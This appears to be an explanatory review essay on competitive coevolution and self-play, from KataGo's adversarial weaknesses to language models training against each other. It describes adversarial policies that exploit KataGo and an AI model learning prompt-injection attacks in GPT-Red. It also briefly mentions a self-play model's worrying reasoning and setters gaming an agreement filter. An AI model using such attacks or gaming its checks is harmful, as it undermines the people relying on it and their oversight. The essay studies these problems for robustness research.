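In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost its advantage, winning none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. Its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits, with a slightly different version of the same attack.

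In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. The first was an arms race. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo to withstand the latest adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The second defence was a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods and so might misjudge large rings. They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the new program reached the level of top human players.

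Each defence failed against adversaries trained to beat it:

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
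| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and appears to play as if it could then take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo made this mistake even though it had trained under the rule and its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

The nine-round experiment shows the difference between historical and global progress unusually clearly. With a moderate amount of search, each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against, as well as all the earlier ones. The final version beat all eight adversaries used to train it after the original. A plot of results against ancestral opponents would have looked like a success. But the separately trained adversary, which had never met any of the intermediate versions,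 won 81% of its games against the defended program, with less than 5% of the computation used to train that program.

The defences did help. Against the version from the nine rounds, that adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended program at the same setting. Only the last adversary of the series, with more than five times the share of computation, won often when KataGo searched heavily. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little computation. But training on one kind of ring did not reliably protect KataGo against other kinds, although the differences hardly matter to a human player.

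The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. The results therefore show that the weakness persisted through about a year and a half of targeted training, but not whether the current program still has it.

### Would more training or more varied opponents be enough?

Selection can act on a weakness only if some opponent exploits it, just as the predator robots lost skills that went untested. This is a particular danger in self-play, because a program's opponent tends to have the same gaps in what it has learned. If neither side has learned that a large ring can be captured, neither will try to capture one, and the games will not train either side to defend it.

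This is a plausible account of KataGo's weakness, but the experiments don't prove it. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause because the vision transformer had the same problem, which rules out convolutional networks as the explanation. They acknowledge that the cause could also be deep learning more generally, or that a much deeper transformer might not have the problem.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that more training of the same kind would not have fixed KataGo's weakness. Their adversary worked against both the final network and one from about a quarter of the way through training, so the remaining three quarters had made KataGo much stronger overall without removing the weakness. The adversary did not work well against a still earlier network. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports a similar failure in much smaller games, including simplified poker, where an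 adversary could take away some of a self-play agent's possible actions and further training did not let the agents recover. This is only a loose parallel, because that adversary interferes with the rules instead of playing by them.

Training against more varied opponents is a better answer in principle. Idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, where exploitability is zero, but the proofs don't guarantee that this will happen within a feasible amount of training. The nine-round experiment didn't test variety very thoroughly either, because each adversary developed from the one before and all of them used some form of ring. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing ways to produce many different attacks with less computation, or training against a whole population of strategies. Wang and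 colleagues also think that enough training against adversaries might make KataGo too computationally demanding to exploit, since each new attack on the defended versions took more computation to reach the same win rate.

Adaptive opponents have had more success in recent work with language models. In *GPT-Red* (2026), one model learned to attack others with prompt injections, which are inputs designed to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. On tests held out from training, defenders trained against attackers that kept learning improved faster and ended up more resistant than defenders trained against frozen attackers. This is evidence of global progress, and it supports the view that opponents should keep changing. But the published comparison is an average over held-out tests. KataGo's defended versions would also have done well on average, yet they failed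 when someone trained a new adversary against the finished program.

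## How does the choice of opponents change what is selected for?

The defended versions of KataGo look strong or weak depending on whether we judge them by their average or worst result. The same choice arises during training. A designer who lets opponents determine fitness still decides which opponents a candidate meets and how to combine the results, which amounts to choosing a fitness function.

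In the simplest case, the algorithm adds up the results, perhaps counting some opponents more than others. If opponent j has the weight w_j, and the weights add up to 1, the fitness of candidate i is

$$F(i) = \sum_j w_j\,A(i,j)$$

If the opponents and their weights are fixed, F(i) depends only on candidate i. This makes it an explicit fitness function, even though the designer wrote a list of opponents rather than a formula for quality. In ordinary coevolution, an opponent's weight changes automatically, rising as its copies spread and falling to zero when it dies out. Archives, sampling schemes and leagues let the designer control the weights, and some methods replace the weighted sum with something else.

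### Four rules for choosing a winner

Suppose that four candidates each play ten games against each of three opponents, with these numbers of wins:

| Candidate | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Which candidate is best depends on the solution concept, the rule that defines which candidates count as solutions. Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2013) point out in *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling* that asking for "the best strategy" is too vague without a solution concept.

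A has the best average result, so selecting by an ordinary sum of results favors A. This depends on how the opponents are weighted. If half of the games were against Z and a quarter against each of the others, A would average 4.75 wins and C would average 6.

B wins if the criterion is the best worst case, because it never wins fewer than four games. It is mediocre against everyone, but it would be a sensible choice for someone who expects an enemy to pick the opponent.

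Pareto optimality compares candidates on each opponent separately instead of combining the results. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. A dominates D, so D is excluded even though its average is higher than B's. No candidate dominates A, B or C, so all three count as solutions.

A Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, depends on what the opponents would choose. If the opponents try to minimize the number of wins, the equilibrium is to play A half of the time and C the other half, while the opponents split their games equally between X and Z. The expected number of wins for the mixture of A and C is 5 against X, 6.5 against Y and 5 against Z. B is not part of the equilibrium because even the mixture's worst result is better than B's. In any two-player zero-sum game,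 a mixture with the best possible worst case is an equilibrium strategy, so the best-worst-case rule selects B only when it is restricted to single candidates.

Jaśkowski and colleagues follow Ficici in treating the solution concept, the standard for what counts as a solution, as part of the problem. An algorithm implements a concept only if its candidates never get worse by that standard. This usually requires an archive that grows without limit, so practical algorithms are designed for a concept but can't guarantee that they implement it. According to Jaśkowski and colleagues, the usual form of coevolution was not designed for any known concept.

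### Othello players that differ only in their opponents

Jaśkowski and colleagues then measured how much the opponents matter by evolving players of the board game Othello with five methods. Each player was a list of 64 numbers, one for each square of the board. To choose a move, it scored every position one move ahead by adding the numbers for the squares one side held and subtracting those for the squares the other side held, then compared the scores. All five methods used the same selection and mutation, and each had 120 runs of a million games.

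Each final player then played 50,000 games against random players, whose 64 numbers came from a random number generator. A win counted as one point and a draw as half a point.

| Opponents during training | Average score against random players |
|---|---|
| New random players in every generation | 86.5% |
| A second population, plus random players | 86.4% |
| The player's own population, plus random players | 83.6% |
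| The player's own population | 80.3% |
| A second population | 80.0% |

Coevolution by itself did worst. This is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the top method had trained on random opponents, the same kind used in the test. Random players are mostly weak, so a player can get a high average by beating weak opponents reliably. When the researchers sorted opponents by strength, players trained only on random opponents did well against mediocre ones but relatively poorly against strong ones. In a tournament among players produced by the different methods, training on random opponents was among the worst.

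Both rankings are valid. Training on random opponents selected for a good average against all possible players, as its designers intended. Coevolution gave more weight to strong opponents, which are rare among them. The second population with random players added did well on average against all possible players, and the researchers report that it was also better against strong opponents.

### Rewarding rare wins

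In 1997, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed three techniques for competitive coevolution, which they tested on the games of Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. Competitive fitness sharing changes what a win is worth. If D_i is the set of opponents that candidate i defeats, and n_j is the number of candidates that defeat opponent j, then

$$F(i) = \sum_{j \in D_i} \frac{1}{n_j}$$

Selection can reward rare wins by splitting one point per opponent equally among the candidates that beat it. A candidate with nine wins, each over an opponent that ten candidates beat, then earns 0.9. A candidate whose only win is over an opponent that nobody else can beat earns 1, so it ranks higher.

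The value of beating an opponent now also depends on how many other candidates beat it. Once a second candidate learns to beat the difficult opponent, that win is worth only 0.5, and the nine ordinary wins are together worth more. Selection therefore protects a skill while it is rare, which may give later generations time to combine it with other skills.

Cartlidge and Bullock warn in *Caring versus Sharing* that sharing can also preserve poor strategies, because a population may split into several that form a stable combination, as the hosts did in Cartlidge's coin-toss game. Sharing can't restore selection after disengagement either, because candidates that beat nobody have no wins to share. Cartlidge and Bullock cite Juillé and Pollack's work on cellular automaton rules like those that Pagie and Mitchell evolved. Juillé and Pollack used sharing but still had to limit the difficulty of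 the tests to prevent disengagement.

Rosin and Belew's second technique, shared sampling, reduces the number of contests by choosing a small but varied set of opponents. It starts with the individual that beat the most opponents in the previous generation, then adds one that beat opponents the first lost to, and continues this way until the set is large enough. A random sample, by contrast, might consist of five versions of the same strategy, each with a fifth of the total weight.

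The third technique, the hall of fame, stores the best individual of every generation and tests new candidates against both current opponents and a sample from this archive.

Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, used fitness sharing, shared sampling and a hall of fame to evolve networks for Go on small boards. They switched off one technique at a time and counted the generations until the networks beat GNU Go, a free Go program. This took 7 generations on average with all three techniques, compared with 12 without the hall of fame, 20 without shared sampling and 29 without fitness sharing. GNU Go was a weak benchmark because it was apparently not designed for such small boards. The test also measured only how soon the networks could beat one fixed program, whereas a hall of fame is meant to stop candidates from losing skills later.

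Another comparison by Lubberts and Miikkulainen shows more directly how the opponent limits what evolves. Networks that evolved against GNU Go took 18 generations to beat it and then almost stopped improving. Coevolved networks from a typical run beat it after 5 generations and kept getting better. By the seventh generation they could beat every network that had evolved against GNU Go, but people could still beat them quite easily.

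### The hall of fame and its cost

In Nolfi and Floreano's experiments with predator and prey robots, the hall of fame worked as Rosin and Belew intended. The robots evolved the same two kinds of strategy on each side as before, but evolution now tended to refine a strategy instead of suddenly replacing it. Later champions did better against opponents from the whole run and ended up close to the best possible score. Nolfi and Floreano also matched the ten best robots of each species from these runs against those from the original runs. The hall-of-fame robots tended to be more general, but by less than their scores against opponents from their own runs had suggested.

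Their objection to the method follows from how the weights change. In these experiments, each robot faced ten opponents drawn at random from all the champions so far. After t generations, the expected number that came from the latest ten is

$$10 \cdot \frac{10}{t} = \frac{100}{t}$$

The share of opponents that are recent falls from half at generation 20 to a tenth at generation 100. A robot that can beat its current rivals therefore gains less and less from doing so, while the pressure to beat old champions keeps growing.

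An archive that weights all past champions equally also makes the implicit fitness function, which would otherwise change with the opponents, gradually become almost fixed. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, adding one champion to an archive of t can change a candidate's average result by at most 1/(t + 1), which is about a tenth of a percentage point after 1,000 generations. Miconi and Channon call this "ossification" and argue that selection becomes tailored to the history of one run, which may make the results less general.

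One of Nolfi and Floreano's experiments gives some evidence for this. When the prey had a camera, archive-trained robots tended to lose to those from ordinary coevolution, although results varied a lot between runs. Ordinary coevolution already produced steady progress in that version, so there was less cycling for an archive to prevent.

Designers still use coevolutionary training. *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators* describes a language model that writes game strategies as Python programs, plays them against a changing hall of fame, and revises them after analyzing the results.

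### Each opponent as a separate objective

Any weighted sum lets a gain against one opponent make up for a loss against another. This is how over-specialisation starts. In Pareto coevolution, which Noble and Watson (2001), in *Pareto coevolution*, applied to games, performance against each opponent is a separate dimension, and candidate i ranks above candidate k only if it dominates k:

$$A(i,j) \ge A(k,j)\ \text{ for every opponent } j, \quad\text{and}\quad A(i,j) > A(k,j)\ \text{ for at least one}$$

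For a fixed set of opponents, this ordering contains no loops, even if the game does. If i dominates k and k dominates m, then i dominates m. Against a panel of rock, paper and scissors, for example, none of the three moves dominates another, so the method keeps all three instead of cycling among them.

The price is that dominance becomes rare as the number of opponents grows. Suppose that two candidates each win or lose every contest at random, with even odds. The chance that one of them dominates the other is

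$$2\left[\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^n - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n\right]$$

for n opponents. That is about 59% with three opponents, 11% with ten and 0.6% with twenty. Real results are less random, since a good player tends to beat many opponents, but a large panel can still leave most candidates unranked. A candidate that beats one opponent nobody else can beat also survives, however badly it plays against the rest. Fitness sharing would at least compare that single win with the other candidates' records.

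Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, keep opponents separate without relying on dominance. Their algorithm evolves programs that command small armies in a simulated battle, one side at a time. Each of 100 opponents has its own archive of up to 25 solutions, and a new solution competes for a place only with those that behave similarly against the same opponent. After 100,000 battles, the algorithm sorts the surviving solutions from all the archives into 100 groups by behavior, and the best member of each group becomes an opponent for the other side. This process selects opponents for being good at an unusual way of playing and gives no extra weight to common ones.

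### Four algorithms for predators and prey

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, the source of the spinning predator example, compares four ways of choosing opponents on the same task. All four aim for the best average result. The task used simulated robots 17 centimetres across in a square arena three metres on each side. Predators scored more the sooner they touched the prey, and the prey's score was 1 minus the predator's. The researchers let the prey drive slightly faster so that neither species would win every time.

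In each generation, the algorithms made 40 slightly altered copies of a robot's neural network, tested each copy against ten opponents, and shifted the network in the direction that the results favored. They differed in where the ten opponents came from and in which changes they kept:

- **Archive** is the hall of fame. It stores the best robot of every generation and draws opponents from the store at random.
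- **Maxsolve\*** limits the archive to 25,000 robots. When it is full, the algorithm deletes robots that never do better than some other stored robot against opponents from any of ten phases of the run.
- **Archive\*** evolves ten populations of each species at once, and all of them add champions to a shared archive.
- **Generalist** has no archive. It keeps 80 robots of each species, trains ten of them for 20 generations against ten opponents, and then tests the results against all 80. A trained robot replaces one of the worst of the 80 only if it outperforms it on this wider test.

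The Generalist is the method with held-back opponents that Simione and Nolfi had used earlier.

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* gave each algorithm ten runs of 75 billion simulated time steps, including the steps the Generalist spent on testing. One champion of each species from every run then played all 40 champions of the other species.

| Algorithm | Average score of predators | Average score of prey |
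|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

The Generalist produced significantly better champions than every other method in both species. Two of its ten predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey from the other methods. Archive* was significantly better than Archive, which suggests that drawing on several populations makes an archive more useful. Cross-tests found no significant difference between Archive* and Maxsolve*, although the study's conclusion ranks Archive* higher.

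All four methods made progress over the whole run, at different rates and with different numbers of setbacks. The researchers divided each run into ten phases and tested the final robots against opponents from each one. If progress is steady, older opponents should always be easier to beat. This held over all ten phases for the Generalist, but only over the last four for Archive and Maxsolve*. For Archive*, it held over the last three phases for predators and the last five for prey.

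The comparison doesn't show why the Generalist did better. The method tests changes on unfamiliar opponents, but it also keeps 80 robots of each species, while Archive and Maxsolve* develop only one and Archive* develops ten. A version that kept 80 robots without the unfamiliar opponents would help separate the two explanations. The researchers also tried only one task and say other competitive settings still need testing.

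### Training against an equilibrium

An archive with equal weights gives a hopeless early champion as much influence as a strong recent one. Policy-space response oracles, a method from 2017, calculate the weights from the game instead. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, describe it as a loop of four steps:

1. Each player keeps a growing set of strategies.
2. The algorithm plays every strategy of one player against every strategy of the other and enters the average payoffs in a table.
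3. It calculates from the table how to mix a player's existing strategies, for example by finding the Nash equilibrium.
4. It trains a new strategy to do as well as possible against the opponent's mixture, adds it to the set, and goes back to step 2.

The "oracle" is whatever procedure finds the new strategy in step 4. It can be an exact calculation in a small game, but in a large one it is usually a round of reinforcement learning, which only approximates the best response.

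Rock-paper-scissors shows how the weights on opponents change which strategy is added next. Suppose the archive starts with rock, and each step adds the best response to the weighted opponents. If each new strategy trains only against the latest one, the sequence cycles through rock, paper and scissors forever. If it trains against all earlier strategies equally, the second addition is paper again, because paper beats the rock half of the archive and ties with the paper half. Scissors becomes the best response only once paper makes up more of the archive. With equilibrium weights, all the weight goes to paper once the archive holds rock and paper, because paper does better than rock against either of them, so scissors is added next. The equilibrium of the three moves then gives each a weight of one third. No strategy can beat this mixture on average, so the algorithm can stop.

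Filling the table takes a lot of computation because n strategies on each side produce n² entries. Going from 10 strategies per side to 100 raises the number of pairings from 100 to 10,000. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) name this growing computation as a drawback and add that practical guarantees remain limited for games in which the players' interests are partly shared.

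Their experiments illustrate the second problem. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with 1,000 moves, response oracles ended closer to the equilibrium than any of the six other methods. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating but each can also play safe, the average probability of cooperation with response oracles was only 0.23 over 30 runs. A plain evolutionary method and the method that Shi and colleagues proposed both reached at least 0.99. Playing safe is also an equilibrium of the stag hunt, because it is the best response to an opponent who plays safe, so a method that looks for an equilibrium can settle there even though cooperation is better for both players.

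### AlphaStar's league

In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II after training in a league. According to Anne and colleagues, the league consisted of agents that served as opponents for the main agents. This made the main agents more robust and helped keep them from forgetting strategies or converging on a single one.

Some of the league's members were exploiters. A main agent had to do well against the whole range of opponents, but an exploiter could succeed by finding one weakness in its targets, even if it played badly against everyone else. Selection for a good average would eliminate an exploiter, but it is useful in a league because it puts heavy weight on a flaw that ordinary opponents rarely test. The adversaries that beat KataGo played the same role, but the first of them appeared only after KataGo had finished training.

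### When the opponents are environments

COvolve applies response oracles to a contest between programs that act and the environments in which they act. The language model GPT-5.2 writes both as Python code. In each round, it proposes several changes to the current program, and the algorithm keeps the version that does best in the newest environment. The algorithm then runs all the programs in all the environments, 100 times for each pair, and looks for the mixture with the best worst case:

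$$p^* = \arg\max_p\ \min_j\ \sum_i p_i\,A(i,j)$$

Here p_i is the probability of using program i, and A(i,j) is its success rate in environment j. Finally, the model proposes changes to the environment, and the algorithm keeps the new environment in which this mixture does worst. The environments therefore evolve against a mixture, but each new program still trains on a single environment. The older programs in the mixture preserve earlier skills.

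Sygkounas and colleagues tried this on mazes with locked doors, steering around obstacles and simulated city driving. The environments became more crowded and complex. In the main run, the latest driving program lost some of its ability to handle earlier streets, while the equilibrium mixture kept it. In the mazes, the latest program was also the best on average over all the mazes so far, so there was no lost ability to recover.

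Results were similar on environments from outside the experiment. On three standard mazes, the latest program and the equilibrium mixture scored a perfect 1.00, while an equal mixture of all the programs scored between 0.62 and 0.86. In an unfamiliar town, the equilibrium mixture scored 0.71, the latest program 0.62 and the equal mixture 0.13. These are averages over only two runs, so they are weak evidence that the equilibrium mixture is better than the latest program. The failure of the equal mixture is clearer, and it happened because the mixture often used early programs that could barely drive.

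Choosing the environment with the lowest success rate can favor impossible environments. If the designer allowed a maze without an exit, that maze would be chosen immediately because every program would score zero on it. Sygkounas and colleagues therefore made the language model use helper functions that guarantee a solution.

An alternative is to reward environments for regret, the difference between the success of the best available program and that of the program being tested. Regret is zero for a maze that no program can solve and for one that every program can solve. This reward therefore favors environments that are difficult for the current program but possible for another, much as de Jong and Pollack's evaluators earned credit only for telling learners apart.

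The same scheme can evolve methods for solving mathematical problems. In *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, language models write both the solvers and the generators of their problems. Solvers evolved against a mixture of generators consistently beat solvers that the same search evolved on a fixed set of problems.

### Visitors as the fitness function

The opponents can also be people. Researchers at Brandeis University had found that programs evolved through self-play often colluded at Tron, the game in which some players drove in tight spirals to avoid each other. In September 1997, they put the game on the internet and let visitors play against a population of 100 programs. People had no reason to cooperate in a stalemate, so a program that relied on one would gain nothing.

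Visitors differed greatly in skill, and chance decided which programs met the beginners. The researchers therefore scored each program a by comparing its results with what the same people did against the other programs:

$$F(a) = \sum_h \left(\frac{l(h,a)}{p(h,a)} - \frac{l(h)}{p(h)}\right)\left(1 - e^{-p(h)/10}\right)$$

The sum covers every person h who had played against program a. The first fraction is the share of games against a that the person lost, and the second is the share that the person lost against all programs. The last factor reduces the influence of people who had played only a few games. If someone has lost 12 of 20 games in total but 3 of 4 against a, that person adds (0.75 − 0.60) × 0.86, or about 0.13, to a's fitness. A program gains no fitness from beating a beginner only as often as the other programs do.

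People played only a few hundred games a day. While the server waited for them, a second population evolved through self-play against a training set that included the 15 programs with the best records against people. Whenever all 100 programs on the server had played enough games, the ten best from the second population replaced the ten with the worst records against people.

Over 82 days and about 37,000 games, the programs' share of wins rose from roughly 28% to 55%. People were learning too, so the researchers also did a separate count of only each person's first ten games. In those games, the programs' share rose from about 40% to nearly 74%. This is good evidence that the programs improved if the people who arrived late were as skilled as those who arrived early, which nobody could check.

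The programs' overall share of wins also depended on who was online. It dipped around the 8,000th game, when one person was playing most of the games. The fitness formula compares each result with the human opponent's usual results, so the programs that played this person did not lose their places just because they faced a strong opponent.

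## What are language models selected for when they train against each other?

The rules of Tron determine who wins. Language models often work on tasks without such rules, like writing a scientific paper. When models train against each other on these tasks, what they are selected for depends on both their opponents and the source of the verdicts. Some methods use an anchor, a source of verdicts that the models in training can't change, such as a program that runs code or a set of grades from human experts. In other methods, the models' own answers determine what counts as correct.

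### Setting problems and solving them

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model on programming puzzles that it invented itself. The same model acts as setter and solver. Every puzzle involves a short program in the language Python, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver has to do one of three things:

- predict the output from the program and the input
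- find an input that makes the program produce a given output
- write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs

For the first two kinds of puzzle, the setter writes a program and an input, and the computer runs the program on that input to find the output. The computer rejects programs that crash, call certain risky software packages or give different outputs on two runs. It also checks the solver's answers by running Python code, so neither role can make a wrong answer count as right, though the setter can still write a dull puzzle. Training began from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

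The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and a negative reward for a wrong or badly formatted one. To score the setter, the solver attempts each puzzle several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the setter's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues describe this as rewarding moderate difficulty most. Taken literally, the formula pays most for puzzles that the solver almost never solves. It favors easier ones in practice because the number of attempts is limited. If the solver has a chance p of succeeding on each of n attempts, the expected reward is

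$$E[r] = (1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

The second term is the chance that every attempt fails, in which case the setter gets nothing. With eight attempts, a puzzle with a 1% chance of success per attempt earns the setter 0.07 on average. The average reward peaks at 0.65 when the chance of success is about 26%, then falls to 0.50 at 50% and 0.10 at 90%. With 64 attempts, the peak would move down to about 6%, so the number of attempts helps determine how hard the puzzles become.

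R-Zero, a method that Chengsong Huang and colleagues published in 2025, gives the highest reward to problems that the solver gets right half of the time. *DARC* (2026) writes this kind of reward as −|p − ½|, where p is the solver's chance of success. The target is one half because many training methods compare the solver's attempts at the same problem and reinforce the better ones. If the solver makes two attempts, the chance that exactly one succeeds is 2p(1 − p), which is also greatest when p is one half. If all attempts succeed or all fail, the solver learns nothing from the comparison. This is another case of disengagement, and the reward works against it much as Cartlidge's reduced virulence did.

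The ideal problem difficulty rises as the solver improves. In a simplified model, *DARC* gives the solver an ability φ and each problem a difficulty τ, and sets the chance of success at 1/(1 + e^(τ−φ)). The ideal problem has τ = φ, which gives the solver a 50% chance of solving it. If the solver's ability rises by 1, that chance rises to 73%, and the setter has to find a harder problem. *DARC* argues that this coupling between setter and solver makes training inherently unstable and proposes separating the two roles.

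Zhao and colleagues tested their models on standard coding and mathematics problems that played no part in training. These are the average scores before and after self-play:

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
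| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |

Although every puzzle was about code, the Qwen models improved most in mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1.8 points higher overall than the best comparable model trained on problems from people. Larger Qwen models gained more, while the smallest seemed to stop improving on tasks like the training puzzles.

Zhao and colleagues compare the self-play model's gain of 15.2 points in mathematics with an average gain of 0.65 points for six models that trained on human-written coding problems. That comparison is a little unfair, because four of the six started from a version of the model that already scored 37.0 in mathematics. The two that started from the same model as the self-play version gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, so self-play's advantage is smaller than it looks but still large.

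"Zero data" refers only to this stage of training, since all these models had already learned from huge amounts of human text. The small gain for Llama suggests that the gain from self-play depends heavily on what the starting model can already do. The Llama version also occasionally produced a worrying chain of reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment". Python checked only the model's answers, not the reasoning that led to them.

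### Questions without correct answers

R-Zero's setter and solver start from the same model. The setter writes questions without an answer key, and no program such as Python checks the answers. The algorithm instead treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so its "success rate" is how often the solver gives that answer. It keeps a question if this rate is between 30% and 80%.

A clear question of moderate difficulty can make a solver's answers agree only partly, but so can a question that leaves out information or has two meanings. A filter based on agreement can't distinguish these cases, so the setter is selected for writing questions that the solver answers inconsistently, whatever the reason.

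*Questioning the Questions* (2026) found that a growing proportion of R-Zero's questions were invalid. The filter made this worse, and by the fifth round only 27.64% of the questions that passed it were valid. To test whether invalid questions harm the solver, the researchers trained a model on each of two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one version and repaired by a stronger model in the other, with as little change in difficulty as possible. The comparison indicated that the invalid questions contributed to the solver's decline.

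The setter also repeats itself. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), R-Zero typically stops improving or gets worse after three rounds, and its scores move back towards those of the starting model. Such methods usually penalise similarly worded questions in the same batch. A setter can avoid the penalty by reusing questions from earlier rounds or by rewording a question without changing the reasoning it requires. *Questioning the Questions* found such rewording in R-Zero, where a measure of shared wording had put mathematically equivalent questions into different groups. *R-Diverse* tracks both kinds of repetition, and its solver kept improving for all five rounds of the experiment.

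Other methods bring in outside material. In *SPICE* (2025), the setter bases its questions on a large collection of documents, which gives it information the solver may lack. *SPICE* reports better results in mathematics and general reasoning than self-play without documents. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search environment in a similar way to train models that look things up. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) takes 20% of the solver's training problems from a store of earlier ones, much like a hall of fame. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) has no trained setter, but it still decides which answer is correct by combining the solver's own responses, so the solver's errors remain in the answer key.

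Even good problems may not help if the solver stops varying its answers. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that under one training method, the solver soon gave nearly the same response each time it tried a given problem, so it solved most problems either always or never. The setter could then find almost no problems of middling difficulty, and the solver ended up no better than it did without a setter. Under a different method, the solver's answers stayed varied and the setter's task remained manageable.

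According to a study cited in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), self-play remains stable only if something controls which data enter training and something ties the reward to reality, and collapse is the expected default if either is missing. R-Zero's problems fit this account. But R-Zero and Absolute Zero also differ in subject matter and training methods, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in their results is due to tying the reward to reality.

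### Does playing games improve reasoning?

Games provide an anchor without an answer key, because the rules determine who wins. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by self-play on simple zero-sum games, and its main claim is that this also improves their reasoning outside the games. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey by Zong, Liu and colleagues, describes a related method from 2024 that used a word game. One player knows a secret word and tries to trick the opponent into using it, and the opponent has to work out what the word is. Its developers also reported better reasoning.

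Skills learned in a game could plausibly transfer to other tasks. A language model usually writes out some reasoning before it moves, and training reinforces all the text that led to a win. If a way of thinking that helps in a game, such as considering each possible reply in turn, also helps in mathematics, selection for winning can improve the model at both.

A less interesting explanation is that almost any reinforcement learning may improve a model's scores by teaching it to finish its answers and format them properly. A control can distinguish the two explanations, for instance by giving a model the same amount of training with the rewards shuffled. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving and found a control of this general kind in only 19% of them.

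### Agents and their evaluators

In the methods above, the solver changes but the way of checking its answers stays the same. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, June 2026, revised October) lets the evaluators evolve too. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would be beneficial. Practical versions replace the proof with tests.

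The method evolves the code and instructions around a language model but leaves the model itself alone. Each candidate is a workspace that contains agents for the task, such as a coder, together with evaluators, such as a code reviewer. It also contains a "meta-agent" that edits the workspace to produce offspring. The search proceeds in epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades all the task agents that depend on it.
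2. New evaluators evolve at the same time. The algorithm scores them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known verdicts. For mathematical proofs, these are human grades.
3. At the end of the epoch, the best new evaluator replaces the old one only if it does better on the anchor.
4. After a replacement, the algorithm erases every score that depended on the old evaluator.

Freezing the evaluator makes scores within an epoch comparable. Erasing the scores after each epoch deals with the problem of outdated scores that Reynolds had in the game of tag.

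To avoid choosing an evaluator that was merely lucky, the algorithm uses a cautious estimate of each success rate, the 5th percentile of the rates that are plausible given the results. An evaluator with 9 correct verdicts out of 10 gets about 0.64, while one with 85 out of 100 gets about 0.78 and ranks higher. Iacob and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a replacement can cost. If Q(e) is evaluator e's true score on the anchor, and every estimate is within η of the true score, then

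$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta$$

With estimates accurate to two percentage points, a replacement can therefore lower the true score by at most four.

For coding, the researchers used DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The baseline was a similar search with fixed evaluation. In both searches, the coders ran at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much the model reasons, while the meta-agent that edited their code ran at high effort. The table gives the share of held-out tasks that each coder completed:

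| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with a standard set-up | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
| Best coder from the baseline search | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| Best coder from the Red Queen Gödel Machine | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

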